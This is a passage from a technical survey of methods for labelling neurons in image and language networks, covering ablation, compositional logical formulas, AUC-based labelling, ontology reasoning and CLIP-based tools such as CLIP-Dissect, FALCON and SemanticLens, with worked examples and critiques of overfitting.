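A neuron can overlap with a concept without the network using it to recognise anything. Researchers can check this by ablation.

Earlier research had found that neurons strongly tied to one class were no more important to overall accuracy than others, which made them seem unpromising to study. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single neurons from AlexNet and measured the effect on each class separately. Removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. With 365 classes, even a large loss on a few of them hardly changes the average.

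The 2020 study removed groups of neurons from the 512 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, then measured how well the network could tell one class from all the others. Random guessing scores 50 per cent on this test. For "ski resort", the four most important neurons had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
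| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top twenty neurons reduced accuracy across all 365 classes only slightly, from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. The pattern held for other classes. On average, removing a class's twenty most important neurons reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* finds the evidence from single-neuron ablations weak. Up to 37 neurons in a ResNet can match "airplane", and it predicts that removing all of them would probably do little harm to the network's detection of aeroplanes. The results for groups of twenty make this less plausible but don't refute it, because Bau and colleagues chose the neurons in those groups by how much their removal hurt performance on a class, not by their labels. The experiment shows that a few neurons matter a great deal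 to each class and that, for ski resorts, the most important ones have fitting labels. A direct test would remove every neuron with a given label.

### Switching neurons off and on in an image generator

Experiments on image generators come closer to that test. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to turn random numbers into pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real photographs. Nobody has annotated these new pictures, but a segmentation model can mark what they contain. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined a generator of dining rooms and found a neuron that matched tables of many shapes and colours with an IoU of 0.34.

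In a model that generates church scenes, the 2020 study removed the twenty neurons with the highest IoU for "tree". Across 10,000 pictures, tree pixels fell by 53.3 per cent. Buildings stayed the same, and walls that the trees had hidden became visible. The researchers chose the neurons by their match with the concept, so the result is good evidence that the label describes something the neurons do. Some trees remained, so other neurons must also help to produce them.

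Forcing neurons to high activations could also add objects. Turning on twenty "door" neurons added doors to buildings, often in place of a window, but almost never added them to trees or the sky. The neurons' effect therefore depends on the rest of the scene, and the label "door" doesn't capture that dependence.

IoU is not the best guide to which neurons produce an object, however. *GAN Dissection* also searches for them directly by measuring the average causal effect of a set of neurons U on a concept c:

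δ(U → c) = E[s_c(xᵢ)] − E[s_c(xₐ)]

Here s_c marks where the concept appears in a picture, xᵢ is the picture with the neurons forced on, xₐ is the same picture with them forced off, and E is the average over pictures and positions. Removing neurons chosen for a high causal effect eliminated more trees than removing neurons with the highest IoU.

### What annotations buy and what they cost

Pixel annotations are useful mainly because they let anyone check a neuron's label against specific regions of an image. If the label is "lamp", a person can lay the neuron's activation mask over the annotated lamps and see where the two differ. The search also scores every concept in a fixed list, so a researcher can see how close the runner-up came. The same network, images and thresholds always give the same label.

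Besides the labour of annotation, the main drawback is that the list of concepts is fixed. A neuron without a label may not respond to anything people could name, or, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, it may respond to a concept missing from Broden. A neuron may also get the label of a concept that is only similar to the one it responds to, and this mistake is harder to notice than a missing label.

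Even a complete list of concepts would not be enough for neurons that respond to more than one thing. Bau and colleagues show one GoogLeNet neuron that was active on both horses and dogs, and another that was active on both white ellipsoids and jets. Network Dissection keeps only the highest-scoring concept for each neuron, so it can label the first neuron "horse" or "dog" but not both, unless researchers extend it to combinations of concepts.

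## Logical combinations of concepts and ontologies

The label "horse OR dog" would describe the GoogLeNet neuron that was active on both horses and dogs better than either word alone. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection to search for labels of this kind, which are logical formulas built from annotated concepts. For example, a neuron that responds to water that is not blue could be labelled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

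### Combining concept masks

Logical operators can combine two of Network Dissection's concept masks pixel by pixel. OR marks a pixel if at least one of the concepts covers it, AND marks it if both do, and AND NOT marks it if only the first does. The result is another mask, so researchers can compute its IoU with the neuron's activations as they do for a single concept.

In the earlier example, a neuron was active on 400 pixels, "crosswalk" covered 600, and the overlap was 200, so the IoU was 0.25. Suppose "ladder" covers 300 pixels, none of them on a crosswalk, and the neuron is active on 150 of these. The formula "crosswalk OR ladder" covers 900 pixels, and the neuron is active on 350 of them. The union is 400 + 900 − 350 = 950 pixels, so the IoU rises to 350/950, or about 0.37.

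AND NOT can raise the score by removing pixels. Suppose 300 of the 600 crosswalk pixels are yellow and the neuron is active on only 20 of those. "Crosswalk AND NOT yellow" then covers 300 pixels, and the neuron is active on 180 of them, which gives an IoU of 180/520, or about 0.35.

With the 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used for images, there are about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, counting each order separately. They therefore use beam search, which extends only the most promising formulas:

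1. Compute the IoU of every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of the ten to every concept in turn, using each operator, and compute the IoU of the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas, and repeat step 2 until they reach the length limit.
4. Label the neuron with the formula that has the highest IoU.

This method is the same as Network Dissection when the limit is one concept. The search can miss good formulas when the limit is higher. If two concepts score well together but poorly alone, the search drops both in the first step and never tests the combination.

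### Why longer formulas score higher

Suppose a formula shares I pixels with the activation and their union has U pixels. Adding a separate concept with OR covers i more pixels where the neuron is active and e more where it isn't. The active pixels were already part of the union, so the new score is

(I + i) / (U + e)

which is higher than I/U whenever i/e is greater than I/U. The lower the current score, the easier this is. At an IoU of 0.25, a concept of 300 pixels improves the formula if it shares more than 60 pixels with the activation. The average neuron that Mu and Andreas studied scored only 0.059 with its best single concept. At that score, 17 shared pixels out of 300 are enough, so a concept can improve the label even if 94 per cent of its area lies outside the active region.

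The improvement is genuine if the added concept helps predict where the neuron will be active in new images, and overfitting if the concept only coincides by chance with the activations in the probing dataset. With about a thousand concepts to try at each step, some chance matches are likely. Rare concepts are a particular risk because, if a concept occurs in only ten images, most of its overlap may come from one or two of them.

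Researchers can check for overfitting by choosing the formula on half of the images and computing its IoU on the other half, where an accidental match should lose its advantage. Mu and Andreas report IoU on the same images they used for the search, so their scores can't distinguish a real match from an accidental one. Overfitting gets worse as formulas get longer. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, note that the highest attainable IoU would approach 1 if formulas could grow without limit. Most later work stops at three concepts, partly because people also find long formulas hard to use.

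### Formulas for an image classifier

Mu and Andreas labelled the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten, and longer formulas added little. For one neuron, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, scored 0.17. The neuron apparently responds to sports grounds in general.

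They also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 of them (69 per cent) had learned a meaningful combination. In 50 of these, the words in the formula were related, for example all to do with bathrooms. In another 28, the words seemed unrelated but the images shared a visual feature. For instance, the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, which nobody had annotated. The remaining 10 responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

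The other 40 neurons (31 per cent) were polysemantic. This figure depends on the inspectors' judgment, because someone who didn't notice the rails would have counted the cradle neuron as polysemantic too. It also depends on the vocabulary. If "vertical rails" had been in the dataset, one concept might have been enough for that neuron.

Longer formulas also gave neurons more distinctive labels. With one concept, 15 neurons had the label "pool table", and only 42 per cent of labels were unique, compared with 97 per cent with three concepts. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that neurons are specialised. However, two neurons are unlikely to get the same formula when there are billions to choose from, so some of the increase would occur even if the neurons behaved very similarly.

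The researchers used the formulas to predict some of the network's mistakes. One neuron that contributes to the class "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue. When the researchers made the water in a picture blue, the network's prediction changed to "grotto". Three other networks with different architectures made the same mistake, which suggests it comes from a bias in the training data. Another neuron contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room". The igloo did not cause this mistake in the other networks.

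### Formulas for a language-inference model

The method also works on text, with sentences in place of pixels. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Mu and Andreas examined a layer of 1,024 neurons in such a model, using 10,000 sentence pairs. They counted a neuron as active on a pair if its activation was above zero, and left out neurons that were active on fewer than 500 pairs.

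The concepts were simple properties of the sentences, including whether each of the 2,000 most common words occurred in the premise or in the hypothesis, which parts of speech occurred, and how many words the two sentences shared. Another operator, NEIGHBORS, stood for any of the five words closest in meaning to a given word. A program could compute all of these properties, so this experiment needed no manual annotation.

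Many neurons followed crude rules. One activated when the hypothesis contained "nobody" and pushed the model towards "contradiction". This shortcut works on the training data, where hypotheses with "nobody" often contradict the premise. The researchers exploited it with a premise about three women preparing a meal in a kitchen. The model correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as implied by the premise. When they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model predicted "contradiction", although the premise doesn't rule this out. Other neurons responded to high word overlap between the sentences, or to "man" in the premise but not in the hypothesis.

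Formulas with a high IoU were not always useful explanations. The formula for neuron 473 scored 0.586, far above any of the image scores mentioned so far, but Mu and Andreas describe the neuron's function as unclear. The formula requires little more than a noun in the premise and the absence of a few words from the hypothesis, which is true of most sentence pairs. If a neuron is active on 60 per cent of pairs, a formula that is true of every pair has an IoU of 0.6.

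To find out whether neurons with better explanations help the model, they measured its accuracy on the inputs that activated each neuron. Accuracy rose with IoU in the image classifier (a correlation of 0.31) but fell with it in the language model (−0.60). This difference makes sense because the concepts available for images, such as objects and colours, are useful for recognising scenes, while a rule about single words is too simple for deciding whether one sentence implies another. A neuron that such a rule describes well is probably relying on a shortcut.

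*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, criticises the lack of separate validation for the formulas. The edited sentences and pictures partly address this, since they test predictions on new inputs, but they are a few chosen examples rather than a systematic test. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a model encodes a concept, or the lack of a formula as proof that it doesn't.

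### Labelling five ranges of activation

The image formulas above describe only the top 0.5 per cent of a neuron's activations. Clustered Compositional Explanations, which La Rosa and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds a separate formula for each of five activation ranges. It uses K-Means, an algorithm that groups nearby values, to divide a neuron's non-zero activations into five clusters. For each cluster, it marks the pixels whose activation falls between the cluster's lowest and highest values, then searches for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with those pixels. Using more than five clusters mostly produced repeated labels.

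Running the original search five times per neuron would be slow, because one search took about an hour. La Rosa and colleagues reduced this to under two minutes by first estimating each formula's IoU from the sizes of the concept regions and the rectangles that enclose them. The search then had to compute the true IoU of only 129 formulas on average, compared with almost 40,000 before. The estimate is never lower than the true IoU, so the search still finds the best formula beam search could reach.

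The table shows the results for the last layer of a ResNet-18.

| Range of activations | Mean IoU | Neurons with an "unspecialized" label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The unspecialized labels are the widely shared colour formulas mentioned earlier, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". La Rosa and colleagues found that neurons in untrained networks get such labels in all five ranges. They conclude that these are default labels, which the search returns when activations have no particular relation to the concepts.

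The lowest range therefore has the highest scores and the least informative labels. Much of its IoU may come from the size of the regions. If a range covers 30 per cent of all pixels and an unrelated colour formula covers 40 per cent, they share 12 per cent by chance. The union is 58 per cent, so the IoU is 0.21. Researchers can't compare scores between ranges without considering how much of the images each range covers.

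Closeness to zero seems to make activations unspecialized. In a ResNet layer with ReLU, the activations near zero are the smallest. In a DenseNet layer without ReLU, activations can be negative, so those near zero fall in the middle of the five ranges. In the DenseNet layer, 95 per cent of the middle ranges had unspecialized labels, compared with only 5 per cent of the lowest and highest ranges. Strongly negative activations can therefore be as specific as strongly positive ones, and a method that uses only the most-activating examples would miss them.

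Many neurons show what La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialization between the activations that receive default labels and the highest activations. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rises. Lower activations often fall on the surroundings of the object that produces the highest ones. Other neurons respond to unrelated things at different activation levels. The labels for neuron 368, for example, include a windmill, a closet and an amusement park.

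The researchers inspected 128 neurons and judged about 85 per cent to be polysemantic across the whole activation range, whereas Mu and Andreas had found 31 per cent at the highest activations. Part of the increase comes from a stricter test, in which all five of a neuron's labels had to be related for it not to count as polysemantic.

### How close beam search comes to the best formula

Beam search examines only a small part of the possible formulas, so for years nobody knew how much better the best formula might be than the one it found. La Rosa and Gilpin answered this with a search guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU among those that add different concepts one at a time using OR, AND and AND NOT. In their experiments, formulas had at most three concepts.

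Their method rewrites the IoU of a formula as

IoU = shared pixels / (active pixels + extra pixels)

where the extra pixels are those that the formula covers but on which the neuron isn't active. The number of active pixels is fixed, so the search only needs to know the shared and extra pixels. It counts both once for every single concept. For combinations, it then calculates limits from these counts, which is much faster than overlaying the masks.

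The limits are exact for pixels that have only one concept label. OR adds the two concepts' counts, AND gives zero, and AND NOT keeps the first concept's count. Pixels with several labels are harder to bound, because the counts don't show how much the two concepts overlap.

The crosswalk example shows how the limits work. "Crosswalk" shares 200 pixels with the neuron and has 400 extra ones, while "road" shares 300 and has 1,700 extra ones. Suppose all these pixels have several labels. "Crosswalk OR road" must then share between 300 and 400 pixels with the neuron, since the neuron is active on only 400, and have between 1,700 and 2,100 extra ones. Its IoU therefore lies between 300/2,500 = 0.12 and 400/2,100 = 0.19. "Crosswalk" alone scores 0.25, so the search can reject "crosswalk OR road" as a final label without comparing any masks.

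The rejected formula might still score well with a third concept. The search therefore calculates an upper limit on the score of any extension, assuming that the added concepts contribute as much overlap and as few extra pixels as possible. If this limit is lower than a score that another formula is certain to reach, the search discards the formula and all its extensions. Otherwise, it continues with the formula that has the highest upper limit. The limits may be too high but never too low, so the search can't discard the best formula.

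La Rosa and Gilpin compared the results with those of beam search on Broden, where concepts often overlap.

| Network | Beam-search results that were not optimal | Mean IoU of those results | Mean IoU of the best formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Roughly 10 to 40 per cent of the labels were not the best available, but their IoU was only slightly lower, so beam search was adequate for comparing average scores between networks. The individual labels are less reliable, because most of the suboptimal formulas contained different concepts from the best ones.

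Sometimes beam search and the exact search chose the same concepts but combined them into formulas with different meanings. Beam search labeled one neuron "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the data don't support this. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU without that implication.

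The exact search took about 1.6 hours per neuron on Broden with the ResNet, about as long as the original beam search. A beam search that uses the new limits took about two minutes. The exact search is slower when a neuron matches no concept well or when few pixels have just one label, as in the language-inference experiment. It also does nothing to prevent overfitting, because it will return an accidental match if that match has the highest IoU.

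### Class labels in place of masks

The image methods described so far need a person or a segmentation model to outline every concept. According to *CoSy*, a 2024 framework for evaluating textual explanations, the compositional method is also mainly suited to convolutional neurons, whose activation maps can be compared with the outlines. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which avoids both restrictions because it needs only one activation per image and a list of the concepts in the image.

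INVERT replaces IoU with AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a neuron f and a concept c,

AUC(f, c) = (number of pairs with f(x) < f(y)) / (number of all pairs)

where each pair consists of an image x without the concept and an image y with it. The AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random image without it. A value of 1 means that the neuron ranks every image with the concept above every other image, and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

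The ten photographs used earlier to compare selection rules illustrate this. In descending order of activation, they were three crosswalks, a ladder, a Venetian blind, a hedge beside a road, a motorway and a kitchen, followed by a bedroom and the sky, both at zero. "Road" applies to the crosswalks, the hedge and the motorway, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one photograph with a road and one without. The crosswalks each rank above all five photographs without a road, and the hedge and the motorway each rank above three, so the AUC is (15 + 3 + 3)/25 = 0.84. "Crosswalk" has an AUC of 1, because all three crosswalks rank above everything else. But "parallel bars", which applies to the crosswalks, the ladder and the blind, also has an AUC of 1.

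AUC doesn't distinguish between these two labels, and it tends to be higher for narrow concepts. In the extreme case, a concept that occurs only in the single most-activating image has an AUC of 1. Bykov and colleagues therefore let users set a minimum share of the images that a label must cover. A minimum of 40 per cent would exclude "crosswalk" from the example and keep "parallel bars".

INVERT also uses beam search to combine concepts. For one set of experiments, the researchers took 50,000 ImageNet images with 1,000 class labels and added 473 broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The labels for one ResNet-18 neuron show how the minimum share affects the result:

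| Label | Images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| (Recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| (Public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

Broader labels are less precise, and the method doesn't determine which label is right. An auditor who wants to know everything that might activate the neuron would prefer the last label, while someone who wants to predict its strongest responses would prefer the first.

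Another advantage of AUC is its link to the Mann–Whitney U test, a standard statistical test that estimates how likely a difference in ranks would be if the concept were unrelated to the neuron. One deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, meaning that chance would often produce a difference that large, while INVERT's labels for the same neuron all had p-values below 0.005. However, the test assumes that researchers chose the label in advance. INVERT tries at least 1,473 concepts and keeps the best, and about 74 of these would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the neuron were unrelated to all of them. A fair test would correct for the number of concepts tried or check the chosen label on new images.

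Bykov and colleagues checked INVERT's accuracy on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each stands for one class. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named the right class for 73 to 87 per cent of the neurons, while Network Dissection did so for about 19 per cent. The comparison disadvantaged Network Dissection because output neurons in a classifier have no activation map, and the researchers had to make the concept masks from bounding boxes. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs do have maps, the methods were about equally accurate, at 95 to 99 per cent.

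AUC and IoU often disagree for neurons inside a network. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, the single concepts with the highest AUC had a mean AUC of 0.90 and a mean IoU of 0.006, while those with the highest IoU had a mean AUC of 0.84 and a mean IoU of 0.058. With formulas of two concepts, INVERT's mean AUC rose to 0.997 while the IoU fell to 0.002. Such a large gain from one extra concept may well be overfitting, since the second concept can narrow a formula to a few strongly activating images.

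INVERT makes it easy to test a suspicion about a label by adding images. It had labelled one neuron in an ImageNet classifier "African chameleon". ImageNet contains pictures with Chinese watermarks, but no class for them. Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with artificial Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and the neuron's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron was also among the three with the largest weights for the class "carton", so the network was using watermarks to recognise boxes. The first label was the best available in the original dataset, and its score would not have revealed the mistake.

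The labels also had some predictive value on other data. The researchers chose 46 classes from Caltech101, another image collection, and for each found the neuron with the highest AUC for the matching ImageNet concept. Using only these neurons, with no further training, they correctly classified at least 40 per cent of the Caltech images in each of four networks. Guessing would give about 2 per cent, and training a new final layer gave 92 to 98 per cent.

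### Reasoning over a class hierarchy

Concept Induction, the method behind the real crosswalk neuron described at the start, also works with whole images. It searches an ontology, a formal list of classes and the relations between them. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) uses a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia, in which the only relation is that one class is a kind of another.

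The method starts with the object tags people have given each image. A program matches each tag to the class with exactly the same spelling, so an image tagged "door" becomes an example of the class "door". If the hierarchy lists skyscrapers as buildings, an image tagged "skyscraper" also becomes an example of "building", even if nobody gave it that tag. The program ignores the outlines of the objects and the name of the scene.

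Given a neuron's positive images P and negative images N, the program looks for a class description E such that

K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N

where K is the hierarchy together with the tags, and ⊨ means that the conclusion follows logically. The program ranks imperfect descriptions by their coverage, the share of all these images that they classify correctly. A description can combine two classes, such as "mountain" and "bushes", in which case both must be present.

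The crosswalk neuron's highest activation was 10.90, so the cut-offs for positive and negative images were 8.72 (80 per cent of the maximum) and 2.18 (20 per cent). "Cross_walk" ranked first with a coverage of 0.994. In the Google Images test described earlier, 88.7 per cent of the crosswalk pictures and 28.9 per cent of the others activated the neuron. Most of the crosswalk pictures shown as failures were computer-generated, unlike the photographs in the original dataset, and one showed mainly sky and a sign.

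These percentages probably count weaker activations than the 2023 paper states. It defines a neuron as active in this test if it reaches 80 per cent of its maximum activation. By that definition, 43 of the 47 crosswalk pictures in a second set activated the neuron, so the mean activation should be at least 7.98, but the paper reports 4.17. The other results fit a rule that counts any activation above zero. For example, the median activation on other pictures is zero for exactly those neurons that fewer than half of these pictures activated. The later version by Dalal and colleagues gives the same percentages without the 80 per cent definition. The evidence for the label is still good, since the mean on other pictures was only 0.67, but most crosswalks activated the neuron moderately.

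Other neurons show how little a high coverage guarantees.

| Label | Coverage | Pictures of the label that activated the neuron | Other pictures that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross_walk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| Mountain, bushes | 0.995 | 87.0% | 25.0% |
| Central_reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| Dishcloth, toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| Plank, casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |

The two labels with the highest coverage did worst on new pictures. This looks like the same overfitting that affects long formulas, since the method chooses from millions of classes using relatively few positive images. Testing labels on new pictures is therefore essential to the method. Dalal and colleagues count a label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of its pictures activate the neuron, and the labels of 20 of the 64 neurons met this threshold. The rule ignores how the neuron responds to other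 pictures, so "central reservation" passes even though 85 per cent of unrelated pictures also activate its neuron. Dalal and colleagues report more distinct confirmed labels for Concept Induction than for CLIP-Dissect or GPT-4 on the same network.

The method also can't choose freely among the two million classes. A class can appear in a label only if it, or a narrower class below it, matches an object that someone has tagged in the images. The method can therefore generalise from "skyscraper" to "building", but it can't produce "parallel bars" for a neuron that responds to stripes, because the annotators tagged only objects. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that neurons may respond to lines, round shapes, contrasts or colours, and that detecting this would require different annotations and a hierarchy designed for these features.

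## Labelling neurons with image-text models

An image-text model can score how well any phrase matches any picture, so a label such as "parallel bars" is available even if nobody has tagged bars in the photographs. However, the labels then depend on how well the model matches words to images.

### One space for images and texts

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns a text into a list of the same length. Both lists are therefore points in one space. The similarity of a picture x and a text t is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings,

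s(x, t) = I(x) · T(t) / (‖I(x)‖ ‖T(t)‖)

where I and T are the two encoders. The encoders learn from pictures with captions. A batch of N pictures and their N captions allows N² pairings, and training raises the similarity of the N correct pairs while lowering that of the others. After enough batches, a photograph of a crosswalk lies closer to the text "crosswalk" than to the text "kitchen", even if that photograph was not in the training data.

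A human annotator records whether a concept is present, so a similarity has to become something like a probability before it can replace an annotation. One way is the softmax function,

p(t | x) = exp(a · s(x, t)) / Σ exp(a · s(x, t′))

where the sum runs over all candidate texts t′ and the constant a controls how strongly differences in similarity count. These probabilities add up to 1, so the texts compete. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat equally clearly, neither word can get more than 0.5, although an annotator would mark both as present.

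SigLIP is a newer model of the same kind, trained with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), instead of softmax. The sigmoid gives each text its own probability, so "dog" and "cat" can both get 0.95. Oikarinen and Weng chose SigLIP for Linear Explanations because most images contain several concepts.

### CLIP-Dissect step by step

CLIP-Dissect needs the network under study, a set of unlabelled probing images and a list of candidate words. It labels a neuron in three steps.

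1. Compute the similarity of every image to every word with CLIP. The results form a matrix P with one row per image and one column per word.
2. Record the neuron's mean activation on each image, which gives the activation vector q.
3. Compare q with each column of P, and label the neuron with the word whose column matches best.

The comparison in the third step is the hard part. The version that Oikarinen and Weng prefer is called soft weighted pointwise mutual information, or SoftWPMI. It favours a word that fits the neuron's top images better than it fits the top images of other neurons. For neuron k and word t, the fit is

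Fₖ(t) = Πₓ [1 + mₖ(x)(p(t | x) − 1)]

where the product runs over all images and mₖ(x) is the probability that image x belongs to the neuron's top set. An image with m = 1 multiplies the fit by p(t | x), and one with m = 0 leaves it unchanged. The score is then

score(t, k) = log Fₖ(t) − λ log F̄(t)

where F̄(t) is the average fit of the word over all neurons in the layer. The second term penalises words that fit every neuron, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Oikarinen and Weng use λ = 1 and a = 10.

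Suppose there are three photographs and two words, and neuron A responds to crosswalks. The membership values are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Photograph | s("crosswalk") | s("road") | p("crosswalk") | p("road") | Activation of A | Membership for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk from above | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 1 |
| Crosswalk with a crowd | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
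| Motorway | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.8 | 0 |

For "crosswalk", the first photograph contributes a factor of 0.50 and the second contributes 1 + 0.5 × (0.40 − 1) = 0.70, so the fit is 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35. For "road", the factors are 0.50 and 0.80, so the fit is 0.40. On fit alone, neuron A would get the label "road".

Suppose the layer has one other neuron, B, whose top set contains only the motorway. Its fit is 0.20 for "crosswalk" and 0.80 for "road". The average fits are 0.275 and 0.60, so neuron A scores log(0.35/0.275) = 0.24 for "crosswalk" and log(0.40/0.60) = −0.41 for "road". The method labels neuron A "crosswalk" and, by the same calculation, neuron B "road". A neuron's label can therefore depend on the other neurons in the layer.

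In the published version, membership falls only slightly over the top 100 images, from 0.998 to 0.97, but a complete mismatch between a word and an image still lowers the word's fit less when the image ranks further down. The mismatch multiplies the fit by 0.002 if the image is at the top and by 0.03 if it is in hundredth place.

### What CLIP-Dissect achieved

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, where each neuron's correct label is the name of its class. The method named 95 per cent of the neurons correctly when the word list was the 1,000 ImageNet class names and the probing images were ImageNet validation images. Accuracy depended heavily on how the method compared neurons with words. Averaged over four sets of probing images, SoftWPMI labelled 77 per cent of the neurons correctly, compared with 61 per cent for a version with a hard cut-off and 10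 per cent for plain cosine similarity.

The choice of word list was just as important. When the list lacks the class names, most labels can only approximate the right answer, so Oikarinen and Weng used a language model to measure how close each label was in meaning to the class name. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average was 0.42 with 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000 and 0.97 with the class names. The 95 per cent result therefore relied on an unusually favourable list, and nobody has such a list for neurons inside a network.

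CLIP-Dissect can also return a concept that doesn't occur in any of the probing images. Oikarinen and Weng probed the same output neurons with CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures without dogs or birds. The method still gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons, including two heron neurons that it identified from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This works because CLIP measures degrees of similarity, so a picture can be somewhat similar to "heron" without showing one. A method that measured overlap with annotated herons would give every neuron a score of zero on these pictures.

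Neurons inside the network have no correct labels to check against, so Oikarinen and Weng asked online raters whether labels matched the ten most-activating images. The average rating was 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for words picked at random. The surprisingly high rating for random words suggests that some raters were lenient or careless. Oikarinen and Weng themselves also examined images that activated the most interpretable neurons less strongly. The labels fitted most images in the top 0.1 per cent of activations but often fitted those in the top 1 per cent only loosely.

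The method is fast because CLIP embeds the images and words only once, however many neurons are being labelled. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took under four minutes.

### Contrasting images in FALCON

SoftWPMI penalizes words that also fit other neurons, but this is only an indirect way to rule out incidental features of the top images. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj et al., 2023) introduced a more direct method, FALCON, which looks for images that resemble the top examples but don't activate the neuron.

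FALCON first crops each top image to the region that most affected the neuron. It then uses CLIP to find the five closest captions in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned pictures, and splits them into words and phrases. The score of a word w is

score(w) = (1/n) Σ max s

where n is the number of top images and max s is the similarity of the best-matching caption that contains the word, or zero if none of the five does. If 10 out of 15 images have such a caption with a similarity of 0.3, the word scores 10 × 0.3/15 = 0.2. FALCON keeps words that score above 0.08.

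For one neuron, this produced "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded", in descending order. A komondor is a large white dog with a corded coat. FALCON then selected contrasting images, on which the activations of all the other neurons in the layer resembled their average for the top images but the neuron itself was less active than usual. The captions of these images also contained "white" and "dog", so FALCON deleted both words and kept the other four.

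The deletion makes the label more specific, but it removes a word entirely even if the word is partly relevant, as "dog" is to the komondor neuron. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* criticises the method for this.

FALCON also leaves most neurons without a label. Kalibhat and colleagues require more than ten strongly activating images for each neuron, and under 20 per cent of the neurons in the networks they studied met their conditions for an explanation. Some neurons had enough images, but the images shared no recognisable theme. One such neuron responded to both mushrooms and water towers. Pairs of neurons were often easier to interpret, because images that activated both had more in common. But a label for a pair doesn't explain what either neuron does alone. *CoSy* (2024) reports that FALCON's original settings also restrict it to certain layers, which were layers 2 to 4 in a ResNet-18.

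In a study with online raters, FALCON's five best concepts per neuron had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84. Precision is the share of proposed concepts that raters found relevant, and recall is the share of relevant concepts that FALCON proposed. The scores are high, but they apply to neurons that had already passed the selection.

### Searching a network with SemanticLens

The methods so far start with a neuron and look for a word to describe it. An auditor often needs to search in the other direction, for example to find out whether any neuron responds to watermarks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduces SemanticLens, which can search in both directions.

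It represents each neuron as a point in the space of an image-text model. To find this point, it takes the neuron's most-activating images, crops them to the relevant region, embeds each crop and averages the embeddings:

vₖ = (1/n) Σ I(x)

Averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds that differ from one picture to the next. Dreyer and colleagues found that about 30 images were enough for the average to settle. A search for a text t returns the neuron with the highest value of

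s(t, vₖ) − s(empty, vₖ)

where "empty" is an empty text prompt. Subtracting its similarity removes the part of the match that has nothing to do with the words. Labelling uses the same difference, with the neuron held fixed and a list of texts to choose from. If no text on the list matches better than the empty prompt, the neuron stays unlabelled.

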